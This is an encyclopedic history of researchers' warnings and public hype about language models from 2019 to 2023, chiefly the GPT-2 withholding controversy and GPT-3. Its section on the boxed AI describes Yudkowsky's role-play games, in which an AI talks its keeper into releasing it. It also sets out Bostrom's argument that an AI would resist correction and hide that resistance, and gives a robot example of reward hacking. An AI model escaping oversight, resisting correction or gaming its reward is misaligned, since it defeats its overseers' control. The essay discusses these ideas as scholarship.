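# Researchers' warnings and public hype about large language models, 2019 to 2023

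## Language models, the people who warned about them, and the idea of a boxed superintelligence

A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict the next word, which enables it to write, answer questions and hold a conversation. Language models went from a research subject to a topic of everyday conversation between February 2019, when the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI announced one called GPT-2, and November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days.

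Researchers warned about large language models throughout the period from 2019 to 2023. Some worried about fake text and fraud, some about prejudice that the models picked up from their training data, and some about future systems that people might be unable to control. The public often heard instead that a laboratory had built a mind, perhaps a kind of god, and was keeping it locked up. The gap between this story and what the researchers had said varied considerably, and in some cases the researchers' own words were the most alarming.

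### Next-word prediction

Take the unfinished sentence "She filled the kettle to make a pot of". A language model turns the words so far into a list of probabilities for what comes next: say 80 per cent for "tea", 12 per cent for "coffee", and slivers for "soup" and thousands of other words. (These figures are invented.) To write, a program picks a word from the list, usually a likely one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. A page of prose takes a few hundred repetitions. The units are often pieces of words, but the principle is the same. In symbols, the model gives a text of *n* words the probability

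$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}),$$

which is just the chance of each word given everything before it, multiplied together.

Training also relies on guessing the next word. The developers' software shows the network a passage from a book or web page, hides what follows, and gives it a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next word. If that word was "tea", a probability of 0.8 gives a penalty of about 0.22, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The software then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the penalty slightly smaller, and repeats this over billions of words. Nobody programs in rules of grammar or marks statements as true or false.

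A small language model first reduces its prediction error by learning common patterns, such as that "of" often follows "pot" and that sentences end. Most of the remaining errors fall on words that depend on something rare or far back in the text, such as the name of a character who appeared three paragraphs ago, the capital of a small country, or the tone of a legal notice. A model needs more parameters to store these patterns and more text to see them often enough to learn them. Each larger model, trained on more text, could therefore write for longer without an obvious slip, and readers took this for fluency.

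Language models can write fluent falsehoods because training rewards them for predicting likely words, and a false sentence in the style of an encyclopedia can be very likely. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, lists invented historical facts and fabricated references among the known failings of language models. Another is bias against certain groups, which Thais attributes largely to training text scraped from the internet.

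### Misuse, present harms and loss of control

Researchers had written down most of these worries before GPT-2 existed. The standard text on misuse, meaning harm that people do on purpose with a working AI system, is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018). Its 26 signatories came from universities, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital-rights group) and several security organisations. The report covered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years.

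Much of Brundage and colleagues' argument is about the human labour that attacks require. A fraudster who writes each victim a personal email gets better results than one who sends a million identical emails, but reaches far fewer people. Software that does the personal writing removes this trade-off, so more people can attempt the fraud and aim it at more victims. They also expected people to use synthetic text, images and audio to impersonate others online and to sway public opinion. They wanted researchers to explore, among other ideas, changing how openly laboratories publish, by assessing the risks before publication and perhaps granting access centrally under licence. OpenAI tried a version of this with GPT-2 a year later.

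They deliberately left out a lot, including mass unemployment and races in which competing developers skimp on safety, although they called such threats real and urgent. They gave only a few paragraphs to AI that outperforms people at everything.

Research on present harms examines systems already in use and the people they affect. Its best-known early study is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. They found it much less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Thais calls the study a landmark and considers it essential in getting the companies to make their systems safer. A system that learns from text, like one that learns from photographs, takes on the gaps and prejudices in its data, and Gebru later made this argument about language models.

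The founding text on loss of control is *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds people in virtually every field that matters. He argues that high intelligence can go with almost any final aim, so a very intelligent machine need not care about anything people care about. He also argues that a machine can reach almost any aim more easily if it keeps running, gathers resources and stops people from changing that aim. If both claims are right, a machine with a silly goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, has reasons to resist correction and to hide its resistance until it is too late to stop it. The argument assumes a system that has aims and plans towards them better than people can plan against it, but it doesn't require the system to be malicious or conscious.

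Some researchers who worked on AI accidents disliked this framing. Amodei, Olah and colleagues wrote in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that accidents could be discussed without invoking superintelligent agents, and that invoking them could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. In their example, an office-cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its camera, and one rewarded only for clearing the floor may knock over a vase because that is quicker. They expected the danger to grow as machines gained more direct control over the world, and thought that systems that only give people recommendations had relatively limited potential for harm. On that view, a program that only prints text would be among the safer systems.

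The groups had members in common. Only Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both the accidents paper and the misuse report, but several researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk also co-wrote the misuse report. The groups' topics were still distinct. Brundage and colleagues separated deliberate attacks from algorithmic bias, which they described as unintentional, and from AI safety, which they took to concern systems that fail to do what their designers and users intend.

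The sharper disagreement was between people who worked on present harms and people who worked on loss of control. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, trace much of it to different estimates of how likely it is that someone will build an agent nobody can control. Safety researchers concerned with misalignment generally think this will become possible if the technology keeps developing, while AI ethics researchers generally think the chance is negligible in the foreseeable future. This difference leads to disputes about money and urgency, and to the suspicion that anyone who raises extinction must have another motive. The groups also differ in whom they prioritize. Safety researchers try to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers attend first to those who are already most burdened.

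Shazeda Ahmed, who studied AI safety with colleagues at Princeton, is harsher. Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, says the field began as the hobby of a few small communities and became rich and influential, and that Bostrom's book is one common introduction to it. Ahmed fears that the field will make well-documented problems, such as discriminatory hiring software, a lower priority, which is a reasonable concern about attention and funding. She is less convincing when she places the existential danger hundreds of years ahead, because many in the field expected trouble much sooner. Bristow and colleagues similarly reject the label "long term" because failures of control might do serious harm within a decade.

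Bristow and colleagues also find more agreement than the quarrel suggests. People on both sides supported regulation, feared that early design mistakes would be hard to undo, and thought that technology companies seldom took responsibility seriously. The study was written after eighteen months of open letters and public rows, so the split was probably milder in 2018.

### The boxed AI

The idea of a dangerous mind locked in a computer comes from the loss-of-control literature, where it began as a reply to the suggestion that a superintelligence that might be dangerous could be kept on a sealed computer with only a text screen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, often heard this suggestion. He replied that the human keeper would be the weak point, because a mind that thinks faster and better than a human could talk its keeper into letting it out.

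In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky used role-play to try to show that a boxed superintelligence could persuade a person to release it. He played the AI, a volunteer played the gatekeeper, and they typed to each other in a private chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could refuse as stubbornly as he liked but had to keep talking. Yudkowsky could not offer him anything real, and tricking him into typing the release by accident did not count. Yudkowsky agreed to pay Nathan Russell $10 in March, and David McFadzean $20 in July, if they held out. He wrote out the full rules only after the second game, but said he had followed his side of them in both.

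Both gatekeepers let Yudkowsky out. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reported three more games, which he played after people began offering him stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped. Only the participants know what was typed, because secrecy was a condition of playing.

This is thin evidence, and Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal". There were only five games, and there are no transcripts to check. He also preferred opponents who already advocated keeping superhuman AI in a box, so they took the premise seriously before the game began. A player with $10 at stake is also in a different position from a guard who believes that the world is at stake. The games do support the narrower claim that two hours with a determined talker can sometimes change the mind of someone firmly resolved to say no.

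Bostrom discussed the boxed machine as an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box*, a paper he wrote with two Oxford colleagues, examines ways of controlling an oracle and finds considerable difficulties even with this narrow design. In *Superintelligence* he compared the oracle with the "genie", which carries out a command and waits for the next, and the "sovereign", which pursues long-range aims by itself. Reading-group notes on the book, *Superintelligence 15*, give his reason for thinking a genie more dangerous than an oracle. If its keepers plan to confine it tightly anyway, they may do better to give it less access to the world and ask for blueprints instead of actions. The same notes record his view that an AI of any one type could more or less imitate the others, so an AI called an oracle is not necessarily weak.

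All this assumes that the machine is better than people at nearly everything, including reading and persuading the person at the keyboard. It also assumes that the machine pursues some aim steadily enough to benefit from release, and understands that it is confined and that someone can let it out. Yudkowsky allowed at the outset that a box might work for "dumber-than-human AI". His position is therefore compatible with the remark by Amodei and colleagues about systems that only make recommendations, since they had speech systems in mind and he was discussing a superhuman persuader.

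The language models of 2019 did not meet these assumptions. They continued text, but they pursued no plan in the world and retained nothing between sessions, and their output tended to become incoherent within a page or two. They could produce a moving plea for freedom if the prompt read like the opening of a science-fiction story, because science fiction contains many such pleas.

The models resembled the oracle in outward form, in that a person types a question and a machine whose workings nobody can see types an answer. That likeness was enough for the god-in-a-box framing, in which public accounts picture a language model as a confined, near-omnipotent or all-knowing mind. The label is not a researchers' term, though one later chatbot was called God In A Box.

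### Demons, gods and hype

Religious images of computers are much older than language models. In Fredric Brown's short story *Answer* (1954), engineers link all the computers in the universe and ask whether there is a God. "Yes, now there is a God," the machine replies, and a bolt of lightning fuses its switch shut before anyone can turn it off.

Elon Musk gave the best-known real example at MIT in October 2014, a few months after Bostrom's book came out. He said that with artificial intelligence "we are summoning the demon", and compared its developers to the man in old stories who is sure his pentagram and holy water will hold. The pentagram is a box, and its keeper is again too confident in it. Musk helped to found OpenAI the next year. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, was more hopeful. He set up a religious organisation called Way of the Future,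 whose papers described worshipping a godhead based on AI, and *Wired* brought it to wide attention in 2017. Both men were talking about machines that nobody had built. The investor whose essay brought the phrase "God-like AI" to newspaper readers in 2023 was mostly doing the same.

Researchers supplied some of this imagery themselves. Bostrom, for example, took the words "oracle" and "genie" from religion and folk tales and used them in a work of philosophy. Thais complains that developers and critics alike describe AI in magical or superhuman terms, and cites a 2017 paper in which researchers at the laboratory DeepMind described a program that plays the board game Go. They called its play "superhuman" and said that it had learned "without human knowledge". The complaint is half right, since "superhuman" was accurate for Go but "without human knowledge" is easy to misread. The phrase means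 that the program learned without records of human games, although people had built it and given it the rules.

Whether any of this is hype depends on the definition. *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* explains that scholars commonly use the word for a wave of rising expectations, often followed by disappointment. Thais uses a stricter definition, which counts any claim about what an AI system can do that lacks support from sound experiments or rigorous theory. That definition makes almost every forecast hype, including Bostrom's, so it is most useful for claims about existing systems. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) adds that news articles and viral posts about a new AI tool generate hype as well as report it. Bareis's study of ChatGPT, *Ask Me Anything* (2026), belongs to the same line of research. A workable definition for 2019 to 2023 is exaggerated claims, hopeful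 or fearful, that spread because developers, the press and the audience all pass them on.

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for the fearful kind of hype, criticism that, as *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) puts it, "both needs and feeds the hype" around its target. That paper, on American regulation of AI, gives the example of Senator Jeff Merkley, who warned that governments could use emotion-recognition software to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. His warning assumes that the sellers' claims are true, though there is little scientific reason to think that software can read emotions from faces. It might lead to a ban on the software at protests while employers keep using it on job applicants, who would suffer from its mistakes.

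Critics soon also applied the term "criti-hype" to talk of an AI apocalypse, as in Motherboard's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode about Vinsel's idea. Bristow and colleagues report that safety researchers object to opponents using the term as an insult in place of an argument. The safety researchers have a point, because the charge holds only if the claims about the technology are inflated, and that has to be judged by what the system in question could do at the time.

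It also matters whether a warning is conditional. A researcher who writes that a machine with certain abilities would be dangerous has not claimed that any current product has them. If someone repeats the warning without the condition, it becomes a claim that today's product has those abilities, which frightens readers and flatters the manufacturer. Each episode therefore raises three questions: what the researchers wrote, what the public heard, and who, if anyone, changed the message. It may have been a reporter, a rival, a company's publicist, or a researcher who spoke more freely in an interview than on paper. The alarming claim may also have been in the original text.

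## GPT-2 in 2019: a text generator withheld

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The language model had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue almost any opening text in a matching style, sometimes for a page or more. OpenAI, then a non-profit, published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to deceive others. By the next day, newspapers were reporting that OpenAI had made an AI too dangerous to release. Critics have used the phrase against OpenAI ever since, and commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, were still using it as a taunt in 2026.

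### The announcement

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) mostly summarizes research. OpenAI built GPT-2 with nearly the same method as its predecessor, GPT, but gave it more than ten times as many parameters and trained it on more than ten times as much text, taken from eight million web pages. In the best-known sample, the researchers typed two sentences about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and the model continued for nine paragraphs, with an invented biologist and invented quotations.

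The test scores also improved. A common measure of a language model is its perplexity, which comes from the same penalty that drives training. The researchers average this penalty over all *N* words of a test and take the exponential:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 10 means a model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing blindly among ten words. On LAMBADA, a test in which the missing word depends on the wider passage, GPT-2 lowered the best score from 99 to 8.6. People score between one and two. The share of words guessed exactly right improved much less, from 59 to 63 per cent.

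OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-2 repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and made mistakes about the physical world, such as describing fires that burn under water. A good sample usually took several tries. The model wrote something reasonable about half the time on subjects that the web covers heavily, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus or *The Lord of the Rings*, but it could do badly on technical subjects. The researchers also said they had picked the published samples by hand.

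OpenAI's GPT-2 post listed four possible misuses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or faked social media posts, and automating spam and phishing. In each case, a person does the harm and the model saves them work. The post did not suggest that the model might act on its own. Miles Brundage and colleagues had made the same argument about saving labour in their 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. Brundage, the report's lead author, had since joined OpenAI and was one of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 post.

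OpenAI called the decision to hold back the model an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected that other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences, and it promised to return to the subject in six months. The post does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", or even the word "dangerous".

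### How the phrase arose

The Next Web, a technology news site, soon reported how the coverage had come about. OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance, and they had agreed to an embargo, an ordinary arrangement not to publish before a set time. Some also got to try the full model. Reporters at *Wired* typed in "Hillary Clinton and George Soros" and received a political conspiracy theory, according to the World Economic Forum's *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous to release* (2019). The stories all came out when the embargo ended on 14 February.

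The headlines made stronger claims than OpenAI had. Harry Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019), in the *Independent*, opened by saying that the developers themselves considered the software too dangerous to make public. Its second sentence said, more mildly, that they were worried about misuse. The headline of TechRadar's *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release* did not say who had made that judgement, and the article began with the more careful statement that the system could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Nieman Lab's *A new AI fake-news generator may be "too dangerous to release"* (2019) was more cautious in using "may be". In November, *AI wordsmith too dangerous to be released has been released* (2019), from the security company Sophos, still attributed the judgement to GPT-2's creators.

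"Too dangerous to release" was an understandable summary, since OpenAI had refused to publish the model and had given possible misuse as its reason. But adding "say creators" made the developers sound certain, when they had written that they were unsure. The articles mostly explained that OpenAI was worried about people using the model for fake news and impersonation, but someone who saw only the headline could think the model was dangerous in itself.

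OpenAI's representatives made milder claims in interviews than appeared in the headlines. David Luan, its vice president of engineering, told *Wired* only that someone with malicious intent might be able to generate high-quality fake news. One of the week's most alarming quotations came from outside the company. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, told *The Verge* that the technology could fill Twitter, email and the web with plausible prose that would "drown out all other speech and be impossible to filter".

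The Next Web still held OpenAI partly responsible, and with reason. OpenAI's email to journalists was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI models in general, so reporters could easily confuse the two. OpenAI later explained that it had not known GPT-2 to be dangerous but had been unable to rule it out, and that it was more concerned about text generators in general than about GPT-2. The second claim is hard to reconcile with an update to the February post, in which OpenAI ranked the versions of GPT-2 by their risk of misuse and judged the full model substantially riskier than a medium-sized one.

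### The dispute among researchers

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics in language processing had reacted mostly negatively. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could only have withheld it to attract attention. Howard agreed that the model contained no new algorithm, but he thought the first complaint missed the point because every layperson he had spoken to was stunned by the model, and in technology the hard part is often showing that something can be done at all.

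Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, made the complaint as a joke. He wrote on Twitter that every new human could also generate fake news and spread conspiracy theories, and asked whether people should therefore stop making babies. He labelled this as trolling, but the comparison leaves out OpenAI's stated concern about scale, since a person needs many years to learn to write and then produces one comment at a time.

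Matt Gardner, a language researcher at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, objected to how OpenAI had handled access. He wrote that journalists had seen the large model but no researcher he knew of had, and concluded that OpenAI had hyped the story on purpose. The record supports him on access. OpenAI thanked several outsiders, including the language researcher Sam Bowman, for comments on drafts of its post, but reading a draft is different from testing a model, and OpenAI did not announce until May that it was sharing the larger versions with outside partners. Gardner's conclusion about the motive is harder to check.

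Delip Rao, who worked on machine learning, told *The Verge* that OpenAI had not spent enough time proving that the model was dangerous. This was a fair complaint in February, when OpenAI had a list of conceivable misuses and some striking samples but had published no measurement of whether readers believed the text and no evidence that anyone wanted to abuse it.

The most careful argument for release was *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), an open letter in the online magazine The Gradient by Hugh Zhang, one of its editors. Zhang separates destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Society has to restrict access to destructive technologies because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know what it can do. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs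 because few people knew then that photographs could be faked. Now everyone knows about Photoshop, and its harm has been modest. On this view, it was safest to let everyone experiment with GPT-2.

Zhang also doubted that the model was good enough to misuse. In the unicorn story, the animals have one horn in one sentence and four in the next, and scientists who have just discovered them solve a mystery almost two centuries old. He first wrote that the unselected samples were much worse, but he had linked to the wrong page. After Alec Radford of OpenAI pointed this out, Zhang corrected the letter to say that the unselected samples were much closer in quality to the selected ones, which weakens his case considerably. He accepted that a short delay might be wise and asked OpenAI to commit to a date.

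Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in the same magazine, The Gradient, with *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He was less worried about long articles than about astroturfing, the faking of popular support. Someone had recently flooded an American regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, with fake comments against net neutrality, which were exposed because they were nearly identical. A language model can write thousands of comments that all differ, and a comment of two or three sentences is too short for the model's inconsistencies to show.

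He thought the comparison with Photoshop failed because people communicate mainly in words and use pictures as support, so they can learn to distrust photographs without losing much. If they had to distrust every comment from a stranger, websites would probably have to end anonymity, or people would retreat into small circles of acquaintances. But Zelikman admitted that the governments and large companies with the most to gain from such a model could build their own, which he considered a serious difficulty.

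Howard had estimated what that would cost. The original GPT had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. With ten times the parameters, GPT-2 would need about 80 for a month, or ten rented servers at $7.34 an hour each. That came to around $50,000, which he doubled to allow for trial and error. A group willing to take ten months could instead buy eight processors and do it for perhaps $20,000. Withholding the model would therefore stop amateurs and small organisations but not a state trying to disrupt an election, and people trying to detect that state's propaganda would not have the same tool.

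In favour of withholding the model, he thought a delay of at least a couple of months would give people time to prepare. Computer-security researchers warn those affected by a flaw before publishing the details, and he did not want AI researchers to settle on a worse custom. On whether OpenAI should release the model, he wrote, "Frankly, I don't know." His estimates were fairly accurate. Students at Brown University published a model similar to GPT-2 in August, six months after the announcement.

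### From 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion

In May OpenAI said it would publish GPT-2 in steps, from smaller versions to larger ones, and study the effects after each, an approach it called staged release.

| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Research paper and the code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | About 250,000 samples of output from each of the four sizes, for research on detection |
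| August | 774 million | First version of a report on social impacts, and a model legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's text and an updated report |

(OpenAI's first posts gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million.)

Four universities and institutes received access to the larger versions under contract. Cornell studied whether people believed the text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies how useful the model could be to extremists, the University of Oregon bias, and the University of Texas at Austin detection. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the report on the whole exercise, gives the terms. Partners had to send OpenAI their manuscripts 30 days before submitting them and could not publish without its approval, which it could refuse only for safety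 reasons. Gardner's complaint was weaker by then, but these terms meant that the tests were not fully independent.

The delay mattered less and less as other laboratories built similar models. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. The Allen Institute and the University of Washington also held back the large versions of Grover, their fake news generator, at first, and Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, dropped his plan to publish his own copy of GPT-2 after talking to researchers. By November, however, others had published larger models than GPT-2. OpenAI explained that it had kept to its schedule anyway to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

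### What the tests found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. They gave three sizes of the model the opening of a real *New York Times* article, generated 20 continuations with each, kept the three or four most readable from each set, and asked people whether these were credible. In figures OpenAI published in August, 72 per cent of one group of readers found the synthetic articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for the genuine ones.

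A propagandist could have an editor choose the best outputs, but choosing them by hand makes the model look better than it is. In a second study, Kreps and McCain therefore used a script that removed only obvious debris, such as stray advertisements. They scored credibility out of ten, based on clarity, accuracy and believability. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the next size 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Many participants noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible, which is some evidence against Zhang's hope that readers would grow more sceptical.

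OpenAI took the small gap between the two largest GPT-2 models as a reason to release the largest. If a laboratory applied this reasoning to every release, each model would make the next look like a minor addition, and the laboratory could eventually publish a model that it would never have released without those intermediate steps. This hardly mattered for GPT-2, because comparable models were already public.

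Detection worked better than pessimists had feared, but not well enough to rely on. OpenAI adapted an existing language model, RoBERTa, to distinguish the full GPT-2's writing from human writing, and the detector was right about 95 per cent of the time. The test passages were several hundred words long and half were synthetic, whereas most text on the internet came from people. When machine-written text is rare, a larger share of the posts a detector flags are human. If, for illustration, a machine wrote 100 of 10,000 posts and the detector was right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds, it would catch 95 of the 100 but wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900. About five out of six flagged posts would then be human. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9 per cent or more.

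The accuracy also depended on how people used the model. A simpler detector, which counted words and pairs of words, identified 93 per cent of the full model's output when the model chose each word from its 40 most likely candidates, but only 74 per cent when it chose from its whole vocabulary. Fine-tuning GPT-2, which means training it further on a particular kind of text, also made its output harder to detect. OpenAI concluded that websites would have to look at more than the words, such as how fast an account posts and which other accounts share its connection. Sites already used such clues to catch human spammers.

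The most worrying result came from Middlebury, where Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie fine-tuned four copies of GPT-2, one each on white-supremacist manifestos, speeches by the leader of Islamic State, anarchist writings and Marxist-Leninist texts. They asked each model to complete a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world, then fed the last sentence of its answer back in to generate more text. The models soon picked up the vocabulary of their sources, and software that sorted the results by topic found clear clusters for the different ideologies.

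So someone with modest technical skill could have built a propaganda generator for any of these causes. However, the researchers measured words and topics because ideology is hard to score, and they had not yet tested whether readers would find the output convincing. The output was also sometimes inconsistent, as when one passage from the white-supremacist model attacked Christianity for several lines before returning to the usual targets. Grover, which could also detect machine-written text, missed most of the fine-tuned output but almost never flagged human writing. The Middlebury team pointed out that this is still useful to an investigator, because even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from the same network would be good grounds for suspicion.

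OpenAI had also worried about biased language, and its staff tested for it by giving the model short openings and reading at least 100 completions of each. For instance, the model mostly described criminals as men and wrote about God mainly in Christian terms. Solaiman and colleagues called these tests preliminary and noted that no standard method existed. The two largest models did not differ significantly in bias, so the results gave no reason to withhold the larger one.

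OpenAI found almost no actual misuse. Its staff watched public forums where people had organised disinformation or harassment before. Solaiman and colleagues report that they saw some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no code, and that the people discussing it showed little understanding of machine learning. The discussion had died down by mid-May. The researchers believed that media attention after the announcement had prompted it. If so, publicity about the danger had briefly attracted the people OpenAI was worried about.

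This is good evidence that amateurs were not rushing to abuse GPT-2 in 2019. The report acknowledges that it offers little evidence about intelligence services or professional criminals, who do not discuss their plans on open forums. The report also says that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, but does not describe what they did.

### Stunt or rehearsal

Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University, had been an intern at OpenAI and knew some of the researchers. In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, he described the accusation of a publicity stunt more fairly than most of the people who made it. Critics claimed that OpenAI knew reporters like stories about dangerous AI and withheld the model to get coverage, which made OpenAI better known and its safety work look more valuable. As a non-profit that relied partly on donations, OpenAI had a clear interest in such coverage.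 Lowe believed that his former colleagues were sincere, but he acknowledged that outsiders had to take their word for it.

OpenAI certainly wanted coverage. It organised the embargo, gave reporters a model it withheld from scientists, led with its best samples and ended the post with a hiring notice. Some of this is hard to separate from its stated aim of starting a public discussion, which required publicity. Zelikman defended the attention under the heading "Legislation Needs Hype". He thought that withholding the model outright had more effect on lawmakers than promising to publish it some months later.

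The rest of the record suggests that withholding GPT-2 was not just a publicity stunt. OpenAI published the model's failures, hundreds of unselected samples and the number of tries behind the selected ones. It also spent nine months negotiating contracts with universities, then announced that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. It had no need to do any of this if it only wanted a sensation. OpenAI didn't write the phrase that made the story famous, but it could have predicted something like it and did little in advance to prevent it. Its researchers were probably sincere in their caution and also wanted to be noticed for it.

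Staged release seems to have been more useful to OpenAI as practice than as protection against misuse, which it delayed by a few months at most, as Howard had expected. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review in August that the approach had not been particularly useful for GPT-2, because others could copy the work so easily, but that it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the gradual approach but doubted that it had needed so much fanfare. Both judgements look right. OpenAI learned how to share a model under contract and how poorly detectors work, using a model whose failures did little harm. The delay also held back harmless users. Nick Cammarata, an OpenAI researcher who supported the decision, said it made him sad to think of the tinkerers who could not build on the full model.

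The handling of the press was the worst part of the rehearsal. Jack Clark (2024), who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later worked at the rival laboratory Anthropic, looked back on it with some embarrassment in *Import AI 375*. He wrote of "wild-eyed technologists" who had used GPT-2 to make "some very confident claims". This describes the headlines better than the post, in which OpenAI said it was unsure, though Clark may also have been thinking of what he and his colleagues told officials.

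Clark's more useful criticism is that well-informed predictions of misuse tend to come true eventually, but forecasters have a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how badly (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). He considers this a serious problem when people use imagined future risks to justify present policy. He still stood by one recommendation from 2019, that governments should measure the capabilities and spread of AI systems more systematically.

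In March 2025, OpenAI gave a new account of the episode in a statement on its approach to safety. It attributed its handling of GPT-2 to an older outlook, in which it had expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in one sudden leap. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If AGI arrived in a sudden leap, a laboratory could prepare only by treating existing, weaker systems with "outsized caution", which OpenAI wrote it had done with GPT-2. The company now expected progress to be continuous and preferred to learn from putting systems into use.

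Brundage, who had left OpenAI the year before, publicly objected. He said the company had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared what it learned at each step, and that none of this had assumed a sudden leap to AGI. He saw the release as an early example of the gradual approach that OpenAI was now presenting as a change of mind.

The documents of 2019 mostly support Brundage. The February post is about the falling cost of fake text, and its reasoning doesn't involve AGI. OpenAI does cite its charter in the post, where it had predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less, and suggests that GPT-2 might be an early example. The researchers were therefore practising for stronger systems, but that makes sense whether those systems arrive gradually or all at once. "Outsized" is also a judgement in hindsight, since in February 2019 nobody had yet measured how convincing the text was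 or looked for people abusing it.

Brundage's version slightly oversimplifies one point. In February, OpenAI published a small model, withheld the large one and promised to discuss the matter again in six months. It did not announce a plan to release GPT-2 in stages until May. The reporters who wrote in February that OpenAI was refusing to release its model were correct on that point.

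## GPT-3 and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, 2020 to 2021

OpenAI introduced GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, in a paper it posted on 28 May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. This time OpenAI kept the model on its own computers. In June it began letting selected people send text to GPT-3 over the internet and receive the continuation, and it planned to charge for this later.

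Users and newspapers made the strongest claims about GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, and OpenAI's chief executive said the hype was excessive. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the best-known criticism of large language models, appeared in March 2021. The paper had already led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

### The paper and its warnings

If a user gives GPT-3 a few questions about capital cities with their answers, then one question without an answer, the model will usually supply it. The examples make one kind of continuation more likely than the others without changing the model's parameters. Researchers call this few-shot learning, and GPT-2 had shown little of it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right after seeing examples, while a version with 13 billion parameters got about half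 right. Participants in a later workshop, described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a bigger model and more text.

The OpenAI researchers were open about GPT-3's failures. The model contradicted itself in long passages and had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

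The GPT-3 paper's discussion of harms covered misuse, bias and energy use. Its main evidence on misuse was a test of whether people could tell GPT-3's news stories from real ones. The researchers took 25 titles and subtitles from the website newser.com and had models of several sizes write a story of about 200 words for each. A program selected and formatted the outputs, so nobody could pick the best. About 80 Americans per model read a mixture of real and generated stories and judged how likely it was that a human or a machine had written each one.

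Excluding "I don't know" answers, people judging whether a person or GPT-3 had written an article were right only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They were right 76 per cent of the time about the smallest version, and 86 per cent about a deliberately bad model that the researchers included to check that participants were paying attention. A second test, with stories of about 500 words based on Reuters articles, also gave 52 per cent. The most convincing fake was about a split in the United Methodist Church, and only 12 per cent of judgements on it were correct.

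The test was better designed than the first Cornell study of GPT-2, in which researchers hand-picked the most readable outputs. However, it measured whether the prose looked human, which doesn't show that readers would believe the story or act on it.

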